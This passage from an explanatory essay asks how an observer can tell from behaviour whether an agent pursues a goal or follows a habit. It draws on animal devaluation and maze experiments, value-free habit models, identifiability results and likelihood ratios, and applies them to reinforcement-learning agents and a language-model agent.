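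Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for when she can rule one out. We can apply a simple version of it to square A. Suppose the gap was open in a share p of training runs, whichever step the agent took, and that with the gap open the direct step was worth 1 and the detour 0.81. If an experimenter now opens the gap, the observer can rule out the detour only if

p × (1 − 0.81) > 1 − p

The gap must therefore have been open in more than 84% of training runs. The threshold is so high because the agent may have learned that an open gap is a sign of something else. Nobody saw what opening the gap would have done in the runs where it was closed, so the agent's model could include the worst case, in which the detour would have been worth 1 and the direct step nothing. If the gap was almost never open, the observer can learn almost nothing from past behaviour about which way the agent will go.

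Experience in several environments narrows the range of possible models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows something has changed and the nature of the change is completely unspecified, the observer can't rule out any decision.

They also consider agents that notice only differences above a certain size. If that size is 0.19 or more, the observer can't rule out the detour at square A even if the gap was open in every training run. If the agent may be pursuing something other than the reward she has in mind, and she doesn't know how the two are related, she can't rule out either route from its behaviour in training.

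## Follow-up tests and the weight of a single result

When past behaviour doesn't reveal what an agent is pursuing, an experimenter can change the goal and see whether the agent responds. Animal psychologists have two standard ways of doing this. Outcome devaluation makes the reward unwanted and tests whether the animal stops working for it. Contingency degradation gives the animal the reward whether or not it acts. If the animal carries on, psychologists usually conclude that the action is a habit in the strict sense.

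Neither test requires the animal to find a better route. That makes them more direct tests of goal pursuit than removing an obstacle.

### Making the reward unwanted

*Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (Oh and Collins, 2025) counts Christopher Adams's 1982 work among the classic devaluation studies. Adams taught hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, with some rats earning 100 pellets and others 500. He then took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets, and made them ill with injections of lithium chloride. Control rats got the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so they had no reason to link the food to the illness.

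Finally he gave the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than their controls. Those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs, although they had also become averse to the pellets.

Adams withheld the pellets in the last stage because, if each press had still produced one, the rats could have learned during that stage that pressing led to something nasty. Without pellets, a rat could hold back only by combining two things it already knew, that the lever brought pellets and that pellets had made it ill.

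The Q-learning program at square A would behave like the rats that had more training, because its stored value for the detour would fall only after further trips. So an experimenter has to decide how much new experience to allow before concluding that behaviour doesn't depend on its outcome.

Devaluation can also fail for reasons other than habit. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, 1995) reports that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Presumably the other rats had never learned that the pellets were less appealing on a full stomach.

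The strength of the devaluation also matters. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompted people or animals to act. Letting the subjects eat their fill of the reward left these actions intact, but a strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them.

An agent that always plans can still look habitual. Garrett and colleagues (2023) modelled an animal that sorts its experiences into separate situations, each with its own rules. Such an animal could assign the illness to a different situation from the lever, and keep pressing it because its plan for the lever still seems good. Garrett and colleagues call this an "ersatz habit". In their model it appears after long training, as real habits do.

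### Giving the reward for nothing

Contingency degradation changes how much difference an action makes. A common way to measure this is

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and in none of the others, so ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter then also delivers pellets in 10% of the other seconds. Pressing is followed by a pellet as often as before, but ΔP is now 0, and a rat that pressed only to get pellets has no reason to continue.

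Removing a wall is a much weaker change. The detour still leads to the goal, so it is better than doing nothing, even though it is no longer the best option. An agent can therefore have a good reason to keep taking the detour, such as avoiding the effort of finding a new route, but it has no such reason to keep working for a reward that arrives anyway.

### Rats that ran into the wall

An older experiment shows how persistently an animal can keep following a learned route. In 1907, Harvey Carr and John B. Watson trained rats to run through a maze of straight alleys to a food box, then removed the middle section of the maze, which shortened four alleys but left the order of turns the same. *Orientation in the White Rat* (Carr and Watson, 1908) reports that the rats ran at full speed into the walls at the ends of the shortened alleys. One female hit the first wall "with all her strength" and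 didn't run normally again for nine feet.

The seven rats needed about 16 trials each to adjust fully, a number that is often sufficient to learn a maze of that complexity from scratch. The shorter maze also took them longer at first, averaging 27 seconds on their second and third attempts, compared with about 13 once they had adjusted.

The rats then practised in the short maze for three weeks, and the experimenters put the middle section back. The rats tried to turn too early. In one alley they turned into a solid wall, slid along it for several inches, and carried on until they came to the opening.

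Carr and Watson concluded that the rats were timing their turns by sensations from their own movement, unlike the mice on the open platform, which turned by different amounts to reach the same place. But the six sighted rats took one of the shortened corners correctly in 115 of 120 trials, while the only blind rat kept hitting it. This result doesn't fit the conclusion, and Carr and Watson could not explain it.

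Before cutting up the maze, Carr and Watson had also started eight trained rats partway along the route. In 84 trials, the rats wandered for 12.6 feet on average, then suddenly sped up and ran the rest of the route without mistakes. They did 85% of this wandering on the side nearer the start of the maze. Carr and Watson suggest that the rats were retracing their steps to familiar ground, as they had when they got lost during training. An observer who assumed efficient action would have concluded that the rats wanted to get back to the start, although the food was in the other direction.

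These experiments show what triggered each turn, but not whether the run as a whole was a habit or depended on its outcome. The experimenters changed only the route and the starting point, never the food. A rat can run through a fixed series of movements because it is hungry, and such a rat would stop if the food became unpleasant.

### When a kept detour is a false negative

A kept detour produces a false negative for goal pursuit only if the behaviour still depends on the outcome, as it did for the woman who walked round the old building site to her office. If she would have kept walking there every morning with no job to do and nobody to see, the walk would be a strict habit, and an observer who denied that it had a goal would have reached a true negative. The observer's reasoning would still be bad, because the long way round was no evidence that the walk had lost its purpose.

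She only acquired the habit of this walk because it got her to work, but that doesn't show that the walk has a goal. Whether she is pursuing a goal depends on what she would do if the office moved, and we can't infer that from how she formed the habit.

The verdict also depends on which piece of behaviour the observer is considering. Oh and Collins give the example of a driver on the way to a doctor's appointment who turns left at a familiar junction because that is the way to work. The turn doesn't depend on where he is going, but the journey as a whole does, and he'll presumably turn round when he notices. It would be wrong to infer from the turn either that he is driving to work or that he has no destination.

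The dependence can also be partial. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024) places each response somewhere on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control. For example, a mouse might still run to the old edge after its shelter became unpleasant, but less often.

### Habits with and without values

Researchers disagree about what a habit is, and the disagreement affects how we should classify a kept detour. For years, many of them equated habits with model-free learning, so that a habit was an action with a high stored value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit stores no value at all. In their model, taking an action in some situation directly strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whatever the result. The update can be written as

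new strength = old strength + α × (1 if the agent took the action, 0 if not − old strength)

This looks like the Q-learning rule with the reward removed. If the strength starts at 0 and α is 0.01 (an illustrative figure), it reaches 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500. That would fit Adams's rats, which kept responding after the food lost its value only if they had received the longer training.

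The idea that people tend to repeat their previous actions regardless of reward is more than a century old. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) traces it to Edward Thorndike's law of exercise.

In the related chapter *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues group model-free and model-based learning into a single goal-directed system, because both choose by expected reward. The habit system learns to repeat whatever the agent does, including actions that the goal-directed system chose. The researchers simulated an agent that was rewarded half the time it chose action A and never when it chose action B, then swapped the reward rates after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon came to favor B, but the habit system did so only much later, after the agent had been choosing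 B consistently.

On this account, the Q-learning program keeps its detour at square A because it has an out-of-date estimate of a reward it is still pursuing, not because it has a habit, so its failure is a false negative. Unless α is large, the model also gives some support to Shamash and colleagues' argument that one or two practice runs are too few to form a habit.

Oh and Collins propose a rival view that habits are overtrained policies people use to pursue a goal. They had students learn which keys moved a figure through a maze. One group practised with an orange figure for 200 trials and another for 600. Both groups then practised briefly with a blue figure, for which two of the answers were swapped. In the final test, the figure's colour switched at random between orange and blue, and the figure turned black before the critical choice, so participants had to remember which set of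 answers applied.

The researchers measured how much more often people slipped towards the well-practised answers than away from them. Between half a second and one second into the three-second response period, this bias was 0.17 higher in the group with more practice. In the last half-second, the difference was only 0.016 and could easily have been chance. In the model that best fitted the data, people mixed the two learned policies and relied more on the right one as time passed. In that model, a slip comes from using a familiar policy at the wrong moment while still trying to earn the point.

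The evidence for this is fairly thin. Oh and Collins excluded about half their participants, many of them for pressing keys more or less indiscriminately. When they added a small penalty for wrong answers, far fewer people did this, but the effect of practice became harder to detect. The extra practice also made people respond sooner. Oh and Collins acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how practice changes behaviour.

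The two views predict different effects of devaluation. If the points became worthless, someone using a policy to earn them should stop, while a value-free habit would keep biasing her towards the old key unless she deliberately overrode it. Collins changed which keys were correct but not what the points were worth, so their experiment can't distinguish the two views.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found some support for the value-free account. They varied how often people chose an option independently of how much reward it gave, and more frequent choices produced stronger habits. But they also compared six ways of measuring habits and found no evidence that these measured the same thing. A person who looks habitual in one test may not in another, so the result of a single follow-up test also needs to be checked with other tests.

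### How much one result is worth

An observer can express the weight of a test result as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the agent pursues the goal than if it doesn't. She multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio to get her new odds. One of the numbers below comes from the mice, and the rest are illustrative.

Suppose first that there are only two kinds of agent. Efficient pursuers keep the detour 5% of the time, and agents with a fixed routine keep it 95% of the time. A pass then favours goal pursuit by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, and a failure favours a fixed routine by the same ratio. If the observer started with even odds, a single trial would leave her 95% sure either way.

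Now let half the pursuers update slowly and keep the detour 42% of the time, as one group of mice did. Let half the non-pursuers follow a fixed direction, like the compass-follower, and keep the detour only 5% of the time. Averaging within each group gives

P(keeps detour | pursues goal) = (0.05 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.235

P(keeps detour | doesn't pursue goal) = (0.95 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5

A pass now favours goal pursuit by 0.765 / 0.5, or about 1.5 to 1, and a failure counts against it by 0.5 / 0.235, or about 2 to 1. An observer who started from even odds would be 60% sure of goal pursuit after a pass and 32% sure after a failure.

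The two additions do different damage:

| Agents the observer allows for | A pass favours pursuit by | A failure counts against it by |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient pursuers and fixed routines | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| The same, with slow-updating pursuers | 15 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| The same, with fixed-direction agents instead | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| All four kinds | 1.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Slow updating mainly makes a failed test weaker evidence, while fixed directions mainly do this to a passed test. The ratios in every row but the first depend on how common each kind of agent is, which an observer usually doesn't know.

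An observer who repeats the test becomes surer about the agent's route but learns almost nothing about its goal. If each agent stays the same kind throughout and its trials are otherwise independent, ten passes in a row favour pursuit by only 1.007 to 1. These passes nearly rule out slow updaters and fixed routines, but they don't distinguish efficient pursuers from fixed-direction agents, because both pass equally often.

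Moving the goal is a much better test. Suppose that, once the agent has had time to discover the move, 90% of pursuers of either kind follow the goal and 5% of non-pursuers end up there by chance. Following the goal then favours pursuit by 18 to 1. Even if the agent had already failed the removed-obstacle test once, the combined result would favour pursuit by about 8.5 to 1.

None of this is evidence for or against route planning. If planners and wall-followers both pass 95% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds that an agent is one rather than the other.

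### Choosing a follow-up for each case

The best follow-up is one for which the remaining explanations predict different results. This table compares the main cases, including some in which the experimenter changed something other than an obstacle:

| Case | What changed | What the agent did | Explanations in play | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q | A gap opened in the barrier | Kept the detour | Outdated map, known from its code | **Run:** more experience at the gap, through the bonus in Dyna-Q+, which found the shortcut |
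| Fleeing mice | Wall removed | Ran to the old edge in 42% of escapes in one group | Stored response, slow-updating map, or a detour too short to be worth dropping | **Run:** a start nearer the shelter (ran straight there). **Not run:** moved or devalued shelter, longer wall |
| Rats in 1907 | Alleys shortened | Ran into the end walls | Fixed movements in pursuit of food, or a strict habit | **Run:** other starting points, more experience. **Not run:** devalued food |
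| Heist network | No locks in the maze | Took the blue key first 93% of the time | Stored order, leftover value, or failure to detect the missing locks | **Run:** internal probes, which fit a stored order best. **Not run:** blue key placed far away |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Door removed, key left | Took the key in 17% of runs | Attraction to keys, wording of the prompt, or chance | **Run:** internal probes, which didn't settle it. **Not run:** key moved steadily further off the route |
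| T-maze agents | Ice pushed them onto the other path | Often went to the wrong end | Remembering the signal, or relying on location | **Run:** displacement and a swapped signal, which both pointed to location |
| Networks with a gap in the corridor | Gap open | Used it about half the time or nearly always, depending on training | Comparing routes, or repeating a practised one | **Run:** internal probes, which didn't settle it. **Not run:** a gap that was never open in training |
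| Compass-follower | Wall removed | Went straight to the target | Heading for the target, or just north-east | **Worked out on paper:** moved target, which it never reaches |

The most useful experiment not yet done is probably to move the mice's shelter after removing the wall. Mice acting strictly from habit would still run to the old edge, while mice seeking safety should run to the new shelter once they had found it. Devaluing the shelter would be harder, because the experimenter would have to make it frightening without making the mice afraid of the whole platform.

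Explanations that all involve goal pursuit are easier to tell apart when the detour is longer, because only some of them imply that the agent is sensitive to distance. A test could use a longer wall for the mice or a distant blue key for the Heist network.

Some of these follow-ups don't transfer easily from animals to trained networks. An experimenter can feed a rat until it is full or make its food disgusting, but a network whose training has finished has no hunger to satisfy, so the experimenter has to move or remove the goal where the network can see the change. Resuming training with a different reward would test how fast the network learns something new, not what its existing behaviour depends on. A language-model agent is easier to test because the experimenter can write in the prompt that the goal is no longer wanted and see whether the agent still goes to it.
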